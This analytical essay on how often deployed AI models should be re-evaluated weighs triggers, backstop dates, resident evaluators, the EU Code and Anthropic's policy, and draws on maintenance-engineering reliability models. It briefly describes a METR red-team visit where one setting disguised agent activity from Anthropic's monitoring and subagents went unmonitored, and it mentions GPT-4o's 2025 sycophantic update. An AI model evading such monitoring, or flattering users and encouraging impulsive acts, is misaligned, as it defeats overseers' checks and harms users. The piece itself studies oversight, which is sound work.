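On 18 August, a month after the break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then ran more evaluations. *Path to Astra*, also from OpenAI, explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Because OpenAI acted on the early evidence, it knew before releasing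 Astra that the model needed stronger safeguards.

Astra is a favourable case because the signal concerned an ability OpenAI was already testing for, in a model the public could not yet use, just after a serious incident at the company. Signals about a deployed model's behaviour have to come from monitoring its use, and OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. By November 2026, the monitoring covered most internal and external uses of the company's models, including every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

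## The case for combining dates, triggers and continuous review

A company can rely on triggers and still set a backstop date, which is the latest day for the next re-evaluation if no trigger has fired. The triggers deal with changes the company knows about, and the date limits how long a problem can last if every trigger misses it. The next re-evaluation then happens at:

$$t_{next} = \min(t_{trigger},\ t_{last} + B)$$

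The company re-evaluates the model when a trigger fires or when the longest gap it allows between re-evaluations has passed, whichever comes first. Suppose that gap is six months and the last re-evaluation was on 1 January. If connecting the model to customers' email is a trigger and the company does so on 1 March, it re-evaluates then. If no trigger fires, it re-evaluates on 1 July.

The company also has to decide which tests reset the six-month deadline. The March test might cover only the email connection. If the company then counts six months from March, it won't test its biological weapons filter until September, eight months after the filter's last test. Further narrow tests could postpone the filter's test indefinitely. A developer can avoid this by setting a separate deadline for each part of the assessment and resetting only the deadlines for the parts it has tested.

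A more ambitious proposal is to keep outside evaluators at the company all the time. Review would then be continuous, and triggers would only help the evaluators choose what to examine first.

### Evaluators who stay

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest case for this. They define an embedded assessment as one in which independent evaluators get roughly the access that an employee has to a company's systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. Their paper is mainly about how AI companies use models internally, for instance to write code and run experiments, so its argument applies less directly to models the public uses. They suggest, however, that evaluators could also search records of public use for signs of misbehaviour.

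The paper compares four ways to time shorter visits:

- **Ad hoc** visits happen when the developer and the evaluator agree on one. They are easy to set up and good for trying out new methods, but a developer may be readier to invite evaluators when it expects a good result.
- **Periodic** visits happen on fixed dates, such as every three months. They have the same strengths as scheduled tests, but the company has time to tidy its documents beforehand.
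- **Event-based** visits follow agreed triggers, such as a jump in capability or a failed safeguard. They send evaluators where the risk has changed, but many of these events are visible only inside the company, which has to report them.
- **Unannounced** visits give evaluators a better chance of seeing ordinary conditions. They are awkward to arrange, since the company may have to vet people and supply computers at short notice, or even pause a large training run.

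All four leave periods when nobody from outside is looking, so Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence. Resident evaluators could notice changes as they happen and investigate an incident without first negotiating access. They would learn the company's systems once instead of at every visit, and could check that a repair still works months later. The paper also recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly, so its proposal still includes a schedule for publishing findings. Where a continuous presence isn't yet feasible, the paper accepts, as a temporary measure, periodic reviews with extra visits after important events.

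Other industries already have resident inspectors. In the United States, a meat plant can't slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and a federal bank regulator keeps staff at banks with assets above $500 billion. These examples show that businesses can operate with inspectors on site, but they don't show whether permanent inspectors catch more problems than frequent visitors would.

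The best evidence from AI comes from March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one setting disguised an agent's activity so that the monitoring was likely to skip it. Another bug left subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, unmonitored. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours of METR finding it.

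A signal trigger probably would not have fired for either fault, because both were in the monitoring itself. The visit is therefore good evidence for giving outsiders deep access and having them search for hidden failures. It is weaker evidence for keeping them there permanently, since METR found the faults on a one-off visit. The argument for a permanent presence depends more on how often these systems change, because a later update could undo the repair.

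Charnock and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Few organisations can do this work, and they would have to take staff away from pre-release testing and research. The company must host and supervise the evaluators, who may learn its trade secrets. Evaluators who work beside the same people for years may also become reluctant to criticise them. The evaluators could rotate, but each replacement would have to learn the systems, which loses one of the benefits of keeping the same evaluators. Another remedy is to have colleagues outside the company review the findings.

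Reading the records is expensive even with full access. In the Hugging Face investigation, the AI-assisted analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries cost roughly $400,000 in computing.

The paper concludes that the benefits substantially outweigh these costs. It says a continuous presence may be hard to justify where systems change slowly and periodic reviews work about as well, but that such cases are probably few. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised an external team ongoing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised independent evaluators access like an employee's.

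### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice already combines dates and triggers. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its signatories. The Code's safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Its lead drafters assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The Commission's powers to enforce the law behind the Code began on 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

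The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to run light checks at "appropriate trigger points" throughout a model's life (Measure 1.2). A company can define these points by time, computing power, user access or the tools the model can use, among other things, and must justify its choice in its safety framework. It could therefore schedule a light check every Monday, although the Code sets no minimum frequency.

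After release, the company must also monitor the model. The Code's examples include collecting users' feedback, paying people who report faults, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. Under Measure 3.5, the company must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. These evaluators could find a weakness that no ordinary user has run into.

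If the light checks, monitoring or incident reports show a problem, the company must widen its assessment or carry out a full one. Under the Code, the company decides how bad a result must be to require this. In a full assessment, the company identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It can reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are "still appropriate".

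Measure 7.6 makes a full assessment compulsory in two situations after release. One is when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the model's risks. It must then update its Model Report, the safety report that it gives to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Besides new capabilities, new uses and serious incidents, which OpenAI's framework also mentions, the Code's examples of such grounds include:

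- one of the conditions that the company listed in advance as undermining its case has occurred
- the model's tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will do so
- there has been a near miss, or a serious incident with a similar model
- new developments suggest that the earlier tests were inaccurate, or testing methods have materially improved.

These triggers are broad. They include incidents with similar models, so a break-in by one company's agents could require another company to reassess its own model. The last trigger also addresses weaknesses in the original tests, which few change logs would reveal.

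When a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish any assessment that the change requires before releasing the new version. When something else triggers an assessment, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the trigger. That deadline leaves room for a difficult investigation, but it also makes lateness hard to prove.

A company must also give the AI Office an updated Model Report on a schedule, at least every six months, for its most capable models on the market. Two of the three exemptions match those in OpenAI's framework. One covers a model that the company is about to surpass, and the other covers a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one the company has already shown to be safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic releasing its Opus, Sonnet and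 Haiku models together. If Anthropic shows that Opus is safe and protects the other two in a similar way, it has little extra to do for them.

The remaining exemption applies when the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report. It removes much of the value of a backstop date, because a company that hasn't noticed a problem will usually believe that nothing has changed. It is still narrower than OpenAI's version, which depends only on capabilities, because a new tool alone keeps the Code's six-month deadline in place.

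Measure 1.3 has a firmer date, with no exemption. A company must assess its safety framework after 12 months, or as soon as it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework is inadequate or isn't being followed, "whichever is sooner". The draft that Microsoft criticised would have required a report on these questions every six months, so the final version doubles the interval and adds a trigger. But the assessment covers the company's rules and whether it follows them, so a company can complete it without testing a model.

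### What Anthropic's policy requires

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the company promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not anything has changed. Each report covers all models publicly available on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in an earlier report.

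Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis in two cases. The first is when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main catastrophic risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, either by sabotaging important work or by automating research. It then has 30 days to publish.

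Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own judgement, and both concern more capable or riskier models. The policy does not require an extra analysis after a new jailbreak, a new tool or a serious incident involving an older model. Anthropic may well respond to such an event, but it can wait until the next Risk Report to describe the event.

That report could come months after the change. If the coverage date is 30 days before publication and something changes the next day, Anthropic could leave the change out of the current report and publish the next one six months later. The public might then first read about the change nearly seven months after it happened. Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that its staff would not have to add very recent developments at short notice, much as it had once lengthened its testing interval to avoid rushed work.

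Outside review can be slow. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered the company's models as of 15 July, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. An early warning is less useful if outsiders first hear of it four months later.

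A Risk Report must also give evaluation results for every model it covers and discuss how well the safeguards work. The policy does not require new results, so Anthropic could meet the deadline by reanalyzing old ones, though a careful team would rerun old tests where it had any doubt. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. That review should catch a late report, but it does not assess whether the report's conclusions are right.

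### One model over a year

Imagine a company that, like Anthropic, has signed the EU Code and follows Anthropic's policy. On 1 January it starts using a powerful new model internally, and on 1 March it releases it publicly. Its Risk Reports are due on 30 April and 30 October.

| Date | Event | EU Code | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The company starts using the model internally and decides that it is riskier than any it has analysed in public | Light checks at the points the company has chosen | Published analysis by 31 January |
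| 1 March | The company releases the model | Full assessment and Model Report before release | Probably nothing more, since the January analysis covers this model |
| 30 April | A Risk Report is due | Nothing extra | Report covering the model |
| 15 May | The company connects the model to users' email | Full assessment before launch, if the change undermines the case for accepting the risk | Nothing until the next Risk Report |
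| 20 July | A researcher publishes a jailbreak | Full assessment in a reasonable time, on the same condition | Nothing until the next Risk Report |
| 10 September | A routine update breaks the biological weapons filter, and nobody notices | Nothing, unless a light check or monitoring finds the fault | Nothing until the next Risk Report |
| 5 October | Criminals use the model in a serious cyberattack | Incident report within five days of learning of the model's part; full assessment if the attack undermines the case for accepting the risk | Nothing until the next Risk Report |
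| 30 October | A Risk Report is due | Nothing extra | Report covering the model and its safeguards |

The Code guarantees only one full assessment, the one before release. Three more depend on whether the company thinks an event has materially undermined its case. Anthropic's policy guarantees three publications but does not specify any test that the company must repeat.

The entry for 1 March depends on a literal reading of Anthropic's policy. A release requires an extra analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already analysed, and this model was itself analysed in January, so it doesn't meet that condition. The January analysis might have covered only sabotage and automated research, which matter most inside the company. Public release makes biological weapons a more pressing concern, but an analysis of that risk might not come until the April Risk Report. The Code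 fills this gap by requiring a full assessment before release.

The Code's six-month date also helps if the company misjudges a change. Suppose it decides in May that the email connection is too minor for a full assessment. It would still have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report by 1 September, because the exemption for unchanged models does not cover a model with a new tool. That update must rest on a full assessment, so the company would have to examine the connection then.

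The broken filter is the hardest case because it sets off no change trigger. If the company runs a weekly light check that includes questions about biological weapons, it will probably find the fault within days. Without that check, the next good opportunity to find it is the October Risk Report, which must discuss the filter's effectiveness. If staff retest the filter for that report, they will find the fault about seven weeks after it began. If they rely on the result from before the March release, they will wrongly report that the filter works.

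### Whether combining helps

The EU Code has broad triggers, but its six-month deadline doesn't apply when the company believes that nothing has changed. Anthropic's deadline applies whatever has happened, but its triggers cover few events. A company that follows both rules gets broad triggers and a firm deadline, so in this case the combination works better than either rule alone.

Combining them need not double the work either. In the imaginary year, the company might do full assessments in March, May, July and October. If each one restarts the six-month clock, the backstop date never arrives and adds no tests. In a quiet year, the backstop would add two assessments to look for hidden failures. The company could also save work by using the October assessment in its October Risk Report. The Code lets companies refer to reports they have already given the AI Office instead of repeating them.

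Combining the methods does add some burdens. The company must keep a change log, run monitors, argue about which changes are material and still prepare for fixed dates. A company subject to two sets of rules must also prepare two sets of documents, with different definitions and deadlines. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so even tracking the current rule takes some effort.

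Under a combined rule, a company could also use each half as an excuse to weaken the other. It could defend narrow triggers by pointing out that a scheduled report is coming, or defend an exemption from the schedule by pointing to its triggers. Each defence sounds reasonable, but if both are accepted, a hidden failure could get past both the triggers and the schedule. The safest version of the rule would not exempt unchanged models, and would require new tests of the most important safeguards on the backstop date. It could still let the company reuse earlier results for other tests, which would keep the scheduled round much smaller than a full re-evaluation.

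Resident evaluators would still need such a rule. They could test the broken filter on any day, but only if they thought to. METR's employee needed three weeks to examine part of one monitoring system, and a large developer has many systems. After a serious incident, resident evaluators would probably spend weeks on the investigation that Charnock and colleagues recommend, and could neglect everything else. A timetable requiring them to re-examine each major safeguard at least once a quarter would limit how long that neglect could last.

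## Does risk grow with the time since the last evaluation?

A rule that a company must retest its safeguards every quarter seems to assume that safeguards become more likely to fail as the months pass. Airlines once assumed this about aircraft parts and overhauled them at fixed ages, but engineers who went through the records found that most kinds of part did not wear out with age. This finding is a good argument against replacing parts on a schedule. People sometimes take it as an argument against fixed dates in general, but it is a weak argument against scheduled testing, which includes re-evaluation.

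### The hazard rate and the six curves

The hazard rate is the chance that something fails in the next short period, given that it has not failed yet. Suppose an airline buys 1,000 pumps, 800 of them still work at the start of their sixth year, and 40 of those fail during that year. The hazard rate for the sixth year is about 5% (40 out of 800), although only 4% of the original pumps failed in it. In general:

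$$\lambda(t) = \frac{f(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

Here f(t) is the share of the original items failing per unit of time at age t, and F(t) is the share that have failed by that age.

If the hazard rate rises with age, replacing an old part makes a failure less likely. If the rate is flat, a ten-year-old part is no more likely to fail next week than a new one, so replacing it does not reduce the risk. If the rate falls, replacing the old part makes a failure more likely.

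Doubts about overhauling equipment by age go back at least to 1961, when a joint task force of the US aviation regulator and the airlines concluded that reliability and the control of overhaul times were "not necessarily directly associated topics", according to the Navy analyst Tim Allen in Reliabilityweb's *U.S. Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*. The best-known evidence comes from Nowlan and Heap's *Reliability-Centered Maintenance (RCM)* (1978), a report that the US Department of Defense sponsored. Both men worked on maintenance at United Airlines. According to Reliable's maintenance guide *The Six Failure Patterns*, the airline had plotted hazard rates while lengthening the time between overhauls, to find out whether older equipment failed more often. The plots fell into six basic shapes.

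WBDG, an online guide to designing and maintaining buildings, presents United's results alongside those of a 1973 Swedish study of aircraft by Broberg and an early-1980s US Navy study of surface ships.

| Curve | Hazard rate as the item ages | United Airlines | Broberg | Navy ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High at first, then low and flat, then climbing steeply | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| B | Flat or rising slowly, then climbing steeply | 2% | 1% | 17% |
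| C | Rising gradually, with no age at which it jumps | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| D | Low at first, rising quickly to a flat level | 7% | 11% | 6% |
| E | Flat throughout | 14% | 15% | 42% |
| F | High at first, falling to a flat or very slowly rising level | 68% | 66% | 29% |

Engineers call curve A the bathtub curve, and many had thought it typical of equipment in general, but at United it fitted 4% of items. Another 2% followed curve B, which Nowlan and Heap considered characteristic of piston engines, and 5% followed curve C, characteristic of jet engines. The remaining 89% followed curves D, E and F, which have no wear-out zone (an age at which failures start to climb). These percentages are shares of the items studied. WBDG mistakenly describes them as shares of all failures.

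Complexity explains much of this result. A simple part such as a rubber seal has one main way to fail, so seals of the same kind tend to fail at about the same age. A complex machine has dozens of ways to fail, all on different timescales, so the ages at which it is likely to fail are spread out. According to EPRI's *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance* (2002), a guide for nuclear power plants from an American electricity research institute, the combined hazard rate starts to look roughly flat once five or more kinds of wear contribute to it.

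### The submarine data

Allen's article reports a later and more careful test of the same idea. His office, which plans maintenance for US Navy submarines, had plotted hazard rates for 52 types of component, including valves, pumps and refrigeration plants. After the early years, 71% of these types had a constant hazard rate. Another 12% wore out at an identifiable age, and 17% became steadily less reliable throughout their lives.

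Of the submarine components, 29% became less reliable with age, compared with 11% of United's items, 8% of Broberg's and 23% of those on Navy ships. In each of the four studies, most items did not become less reliable with age, but the share that did clearly depends on the equipment and its surroundings. Allen attributes the high figure for Navy ships partly to corrosion at sea.

The studies disagree much more about early failures. Only 8% of the submarine components had a high hazard rate when new, while 72% of United's items did (curves A and F together). One likely reason is that the Navy tests its vessels for a long time before they enter service, and the records Allen used do not include failures during those trials. Thorough testing before release may remove many early failures, or it may just keep them out of the data.

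The shape of a curve also depends on which events the analyst treats as resetting the equipment's age. Allen's office studied a desurger, a device that smooths pressure surges, whose rubber bladder failed much more often after 133 months. When the analysts reset the desurger's age after unplanned repairs and part replacements, its hazard rate climbed steeply at a particular age, as on curve B. The rate rose gradually, as on curve C, when they reset the age only after planned overhauls.

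### Criticisms of the curves

The most serious criticism is that people were already maintaining these parts. If mechanics replace a part shortly before it would have worn out, the records will show few failures from wear, and the part will appear not to age. EPRI agrees that maintenance flattens the curves. But it expects a large, complex machine to have a roughly constant failure rate even without preventive maintenance, because it has so many ways to fail. The criticism is therefore stronger for simple parts than for complex ones. It also means that the 89% figure is a poor guide to how unmaintained equipment would fail.

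Ron Moore and Douglas Plucknette, two maintenance consultants writing on Reliabilityweb, object to the usual labels of "age-related" for curves A to C and "random" for D to F. Curve F is labelled random, yet items that follow it are far more likely to fail when new, which is an effect of age. They also note that the charts have no timescale. The risky early period might last a day for an electronic instrument, a month for a bearing and a year for a transformer. Without a timescale, no one can use a curve to decide how long to wait between checks.

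Allen adds that a flat curve is reliable only up to the oldest age in the data. If no component in the study was more than fifteen years old, the hazard rate could still climb at twenty. His office therefore describes the savings from cancelled overhauls as costs avoided so far, and plans to look at those components again.

### Overhaul and inspection

In a scheduled overhaul, mechanics rebuild or replace a part at a set age even if it is working well. This doesn't lower the chance of failure for a part on curve E, and it raises it for a part on curve F, because the new part starts again in the risky early period. Mechanics can also make mistakes, especially when they take apart complex equipment that needs many adjustments. The aviation publication AIN (2026) still warns aircraft operators that too much maintenance can cause more failures.

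None of this counts against scheduled inspection. Nowlan and Heap listed four tasks that a maintenance schedule can contain:

- rebuilding a part before it reaches a set age
- discarding a part before it reaches a set age
- inspecting a part for signs that it is about to fail
- inspecting a part for a failure that has already happened without the crew noticing.

As Reliable explains, the six curves help an engineer decide whether to set an age limit for rebuilding or discarding a part, but they don't settle whether to inspect it. Inspecting for a coming failure makes sense if the P-F interval, the time between the first detectable sign and the failure, is long enough for someone to act. Inspecting for a hidden failure doesn't require advance signs, because the failure has already happened.

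Each torpedo tube on the Navy's Trident submarines has five hydraulic cylinders, which the maintenance plan required crews to replace every 160 months. According to Reliabilityweb, an engineer in Allen's office found no link between a cylinder's age and its chance of failing, and deleted the requirement, avoiding about $2.3 million in costs. The engineer still relied on existing periodic tests of the cylinders' pressure and speed, which could detect a decline early enough for a crew to repair the cylinder.

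Re-evaluating an AI model is an inspection. It doesn't change the weights, so it can't introduce a new fault, although a repair made afterwards can. Retraining or replacing a model just because it was a year old would be the equivalent of a scheduled overhaul. If a company's models had a flat hazard rate, that would be a reason not to replace them by age, but not a reason to stop testing them.

### How long a hidden failure lasts

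Scheduled tests are useful even when the hazard rate is constant, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a model's biological weapons filter breaks at random, r times a year on average, and nobody notices the fault in normal use. Every T years the company runs a check that always finds the fault, then repairs the filter at once.

The chance that the filter breaks between two checks is about rT. If it does break, it stays broken for half the interval, or T/2, on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected broken time per interval, and dividing by the length of the interval gives the share of all time that the filter spends broken:

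$$U \approx \frac{rT \times T/2}{T} = \frac{rT}{2}$$

EPRI derives the same result for backup equipment in nuclear plants, such as an emergency motor that normally sits idle. In its example, the motor fails once in twenty years on average and staff test it every three months, so it is out of action about 0.6% of the time. That is also the chance that it won't start if an emergency comes at a random moment.

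A filter that breaks once every two years on average (r = 0.5) gives these results:

| Time between checks | Share of time broken, from rT/2 | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 21% |
| Six months | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| One week | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With six-monthly checks, the filter is broken for about six weeks a year, and with monthly checks, for about one week. The exact share of time it is broken is 1 − (1 − e^(−rT))/(rT). The simple formula gives a slightly higher share when checks are far apart, because it includes breakages that occur when the filter is already broken.

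These figures may understate the danger. If the company checks the filter every six months, an attacker who tries once, at a random moment, has a 12% chance of finding it broken, but one who tries every day will get through the first time it breaks unless the company finds the fault within a day.

Testing more often lets a company find each failure sooner, but EPRI points out that it does not reduce the number of failures. A filter that breaks every two years will still do so, however often the company checks it.

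With a flat hazard rate, the filter is no more likely to break this week than in the week after its last test, but the chance that it has already broken keeps growing. For a filter that breaks every two years on average, that chance is about 4% a month after the test, 22% after six months and 39% after a year. A successful test brings it back to zero. So the risk from hidden failures grows with the time since the last evaluation, even if the model isn't ageing. This doesn't apply to failures that users report at once, since the company would already know about them.

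A flat hazard rate also favours evenly spaced tests when a company can't predict when the next hidden failure will start. Suppose failures start at a rate of r a year and the company runs four tests a year. If it tests every three months, the expected broken time is r/8 years. If it leaves gaps of one, one, one and nine months instead, the expected broken time is more than twice as long, because most failures will start in the long gap and then last for months.

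Real checks miss things. If each check has a chance p of finding the fault, the company needs 1/p checks on average to find it. The first comes after half an interval on average, and each further check adds a whole one, so the fault lasts for:

$$T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A monthly light check that finds half of all faults would leave a fault in place for a month and a half on average, the same as a perfect test every three months. But this assumes that a fault missed in March still has a 50% chance of being found in April. If the light check has no questions about biological weapons, it will miss a broken filter for that topic every time, and running it more often won't help.

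### Which curve a deployed model follows

There is no strong reason to think a deployed model's hazard rate is constant over time. A model's weights do not wear out, so if the rate changes, the cause must be an update or something that people outside the company do.

Updates probably cause a burst of early failures. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, attributes the high failure rate of new systems partly to design faults that nobody anticipated. An update to a model or to the software around it can introduce such faults, as Anthropic's changes to its coding tool did. The hazard rate would then jump at each update and fall as the company found and repaired the faults, much like curve F restarting each time. If the risky period after an update lasts several weeks, a product with a new release about every two months, like DeepSeek's, is in that period much of the time.

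Attackers, by contrast, make the hazard rate rise with age as new jailbreaks and better tools accumulate, which would look like curve C. However, the developer may block each jailbreak as it appears, and attackers may lose interest in an old model once a more capable one is available. The hazard rate could then rise for a while before falling.

An update does not completely reset the model either. A new system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so a jailbreak that worked before the update may still work after it. Analysts who measure time from the latest update would therefore get a different curve from those who measure it from the first release, much as Allen's office got two curves for one desurger.

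Time may be the wrong thing to measure. EPRI suggests imagining two identical machines that have started the same number of times, one over a much longer period than the other. If the machine with the longer history would have failed more often, time matters as well as use. EPRI concludes that this is true of most power plant equipment, because parts corrode and lubricants decay while a machine stands idle. An idle model doesn't deteriorate in this way. If nobody used it or worked on ways to attack it for a year, it would be about as safe at the end as at the start. The risk of jailbreaks probably depends more on how many people are trying and how good their methods are than on how much time has passed. The time since the last evaluation is a rough proxy for both, and a worse one for a model whose number of users suddenly grows.

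Failure is also harder to define for a model than for a pump. A weakness may exist from the day of release, an attacker may find it in the fourth month, and it may first cause harm in the seventh. The formula rT/2 applies to faults that start after the last test, such as a filter that breaks in an update, but not to a weakness the tests missed.

These patterns call for different schedules. If problems cluster after updates, a developer should test each update before release, run several light checks in the following weeks and then space them further apart. If attackers' growing knowledge is the main danger, checks should become more frequent as the model ages and include the latest attack methods. A developer that can't tell which pattern applies could test every update and otherwise space its checks evenly, which would at least avoid a long gap at the wrong time.

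### The missing data

No public data seem to settle which pattern is most common. No published study appears to have followed a large group of deployed models and recorded how long after release each serious flaw arose or someone first got past the safeguards. Testers sometimes report how many hours they needed to break a model's safeguards, but that measures one team's effort at one time and does not show whether the model becomes easier or harder to break over time.

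Lists of incidents are not enough either. Allen compares them to newspaper obituaries, which usually include more eighty-year-olds than thirty-year-olds. To work out the risk of death at each age, a reader also needs a census of how many people of that age are alive. Similarly, most AI incidents might involve models less than six months old simply because people mostly use new models. To turn the 44 cases METR has documented into a hazard rate, someone would need to know how many models of each age were in use without causing an incident.

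There may also be too few failures to estimate how often they occur. For a reasonable estimate of a constant failure rate, EPRI suggests observing for about six times the average time between failures. A model with one serious hidden failure every two years would need twelve years of observation, and few models stay in service that long. Ten models would provide the same amount of data in about fourteen months. But EPRI warns that combining data from different plants mixes equipment that people use and maintain differently, and people also use and maintain models from different companies differently.

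An airline with 1,000 copies of a pump can learn from each one, because the copies mostly fail separately. A million people using the same model provide much less information about how it ages. They all depend on the same weights and usually the same filters, so a jailbreak that works for one will probably work for the rest, and an update that breaks a filter can break it for everyone at once.

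## How much warning comes before a failure?

The right interval between tests for hidden failures depends largely on how often they start. Other failures show warning signs first, and for these the right interval depends on how long before the failure the signs appear.

### The P-F interval

A worn bearing usually vibrates for some time before it seizes. Engineers call the point where the fault first becomes detectable P and the failure F, so the P-F interval is the warning time. Reliamag's *P-F Curve Fundamentals* traces the idea to Nowlan and Heap's 1978 report and gives the example of a machine bearing that fails about once every three years. An instrument can detect the fault 12 weeks before the failure, so Reliamag recommends testing every six weeks.

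For a bearing that lasts three years, a yearly test would find only about 23% of faults in time (12/52), because the test has to fall within the 12 weeks of warning. The rarity of a failure is therefore not a reason to check for it less often.

P, the point at which a fault can first be detected, depends on the test as well as the machine. In a hypothetical example from Reliamag, one instrument detects a fault 1,000 hours before the failure and another detects it 800 hours before. The first gives 200 hours more warning on the same machine.

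Warning is useful only if someone has time to act on it. If the P-F interval is W and the company needs a time R to respond, the gap between checks, C, must satisfy:

$$C \leq W - R$$

With a longer gap between checks, some faults will appear just after one check and be too advanced to stop by the next. If the response time R is longer than the warning time W, even constant checking won't prevent the failure, and the company needs a faster response.

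Warning time, like the hazard rate, can depend more on use than on the calendar. NAVAIR (2026), a maintenance manual from the US Naval Air Systems Command, gives the example of a part that needs inspecting every 500 flight hours. Inspecting it every ten months would be enough for the average aircraft, which flies 50 hours a month, but the most heavily used aircraft could fly 900 hours between inspections.

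### A worked example

Suppose a fault in a deployed model shows signs for six weeks before it causes harm, and the company needs two weeks to respond. That leaves four weeks to find the fault. Each check has a 70% chance of finding it.

| Time between checks | Checks in the four weeks | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 1 | 30% |
| Two weeks | 2 | 9% (0.3 × 0.3) |
| One week | 4 | About 1% (0.3 to the fourth power) |

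A common convention is to set the time between checks to half the P-F interval, which here is three weeks. At least one check would always fall within the four weeks, and a second would fall within them a third of the time. The company would therefore miss about 23% of faults.

Gary West, a specialist in reactor maintenance, argues on Reliabilityweb that the half-interval convention is fine for minor failures but too lax for dangerous ones. West recommends a formula from the NAVAIR manual for the number of checks that must fall within the warning time:

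$$n = \frac{\ln(p)}{\ln(1-\theta)}$$

Here θ is the chance that one check finds the fault, and p is the acceptable chance of missing it. In West's example, twelve hidden bolts hold a structure together, and it could collapse two years after the first bolt starts to loosen. An inspector spots a loose bolt 90% of the time, and the owner will accept a risk of 1 in 100,000. The formula gives five inspections in the two years, or one about every five months, while the usual convention gives one a year.

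In the AI example, cutting missed faults to one in a thousand would take six checks over the four weeks, or one every four to five days.

Like the earlier formula for imperfect checks, these figures assume that each check has a fresh chance of finding a fault that the last one missed. Suppose instead that there are ten equally common kinds of fault, and the check always finds seven of them and never finds the other three. It still finds 70% of faults on average, but repeating it doesn't find the rest, so weekly checks would miss 30%, the same as monthly ones.

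### When the warning time varies

Some faults give more warning than others. One bearing may vibrate for ten weeks before it fails, and another for ten hours. In 1984, the operational researchers Christer and Waller published a model in which the time between the first detectable sign and the failure, which they called the delay time, varies from one fault to the next.

Suppose faults start at random moments, and a perfect check every T weeks finds any fault that is present. The share of faults that cause a failure before a check finds them is:

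$$b(T) = \int_0^T \frac{T-h}{T}\, f(h)\, dh$$

Here h is the delay time, and f(h) describes how common each delay time is. If the company checks a system every four weeks, a fault with one week's warning will escape detection when it starts in the first three weeks after a check, so its chance of escaping is 3/4, or (T − h)/T. The integral averages this chance over all delay times. The ordinary P-F interval is the special case in which every fault has the same delay time.

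Variation in warning time greatly affects how many faults scheduled checks miss. If every fault gives exactly four weeks' warning, after subtracting the time to respond, a perfect check every four weeks catches them all. If the warning instead averages four weeks but follows an exponential distribution, in which short warnings are more common than long ones, the same check misses 37% of faults. Checking every two weeks reduces this to 21%, and checking weekly to 12%. Missing only 1% would take nearly two checks a day.

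An average warning time can therefore be badly misleading, so a company needs to know how often the warning is very short. Christer and Waller asked the engineers who repaired each fault how long ago someone could first have noticed it, and how much longer the machine would have kept working. Some AI companies have answered the first question in published post-mortems (accounts of what went wrong).

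### Warning times for AI models

For a deployed model, F can be the moment when it first harms real users in a way that the evaluation should have ruled out. P is the earliest moment when a test or monitor could reasonably have detected the problem. The time between P and F depends on how the failure develops.

Some failures develop gradually. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagined a coding assistant that learns from its users to refuse less often. It might take months to become dangerous. P is the point at which the fall in refusals is large enough to measure, and F is when the assistant first helps with something seriously harmful. A monitor could give warning of this kind of failure, and the P-F arithmetic applies.

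Other failures happen suddenly when a model is updated. If the update makes the model dangerous, the first person to use it after the release may be the first person harmed, so P and F nearly coincide. Monitoring can help end such a failure sooner, but it can't warn of it. The company can create some warning time by testing the update before release or by releasing it to a small group first. A small first release gives everyone else a few days' protection, as long as someone notices the problem.

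A hidden failure, such as a broken filter for biological weapons questions, goes unnoticed until rare circumstances reveal it, so monitoring normal use gives no warning. NAVAIR's manual gives the example of an ejection seat, which may be broken for months before the pilot needs it. The manual calls the moment of need a "demand event", which for the filter is a dangerous question. It classes such a failure as evident instead of hidden if the equipment has an effective built-in test that alerts the operator. For the filter, this could be an automatic test that sends it dangerous questions every hour.

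### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough detail to reconstruct what happened.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
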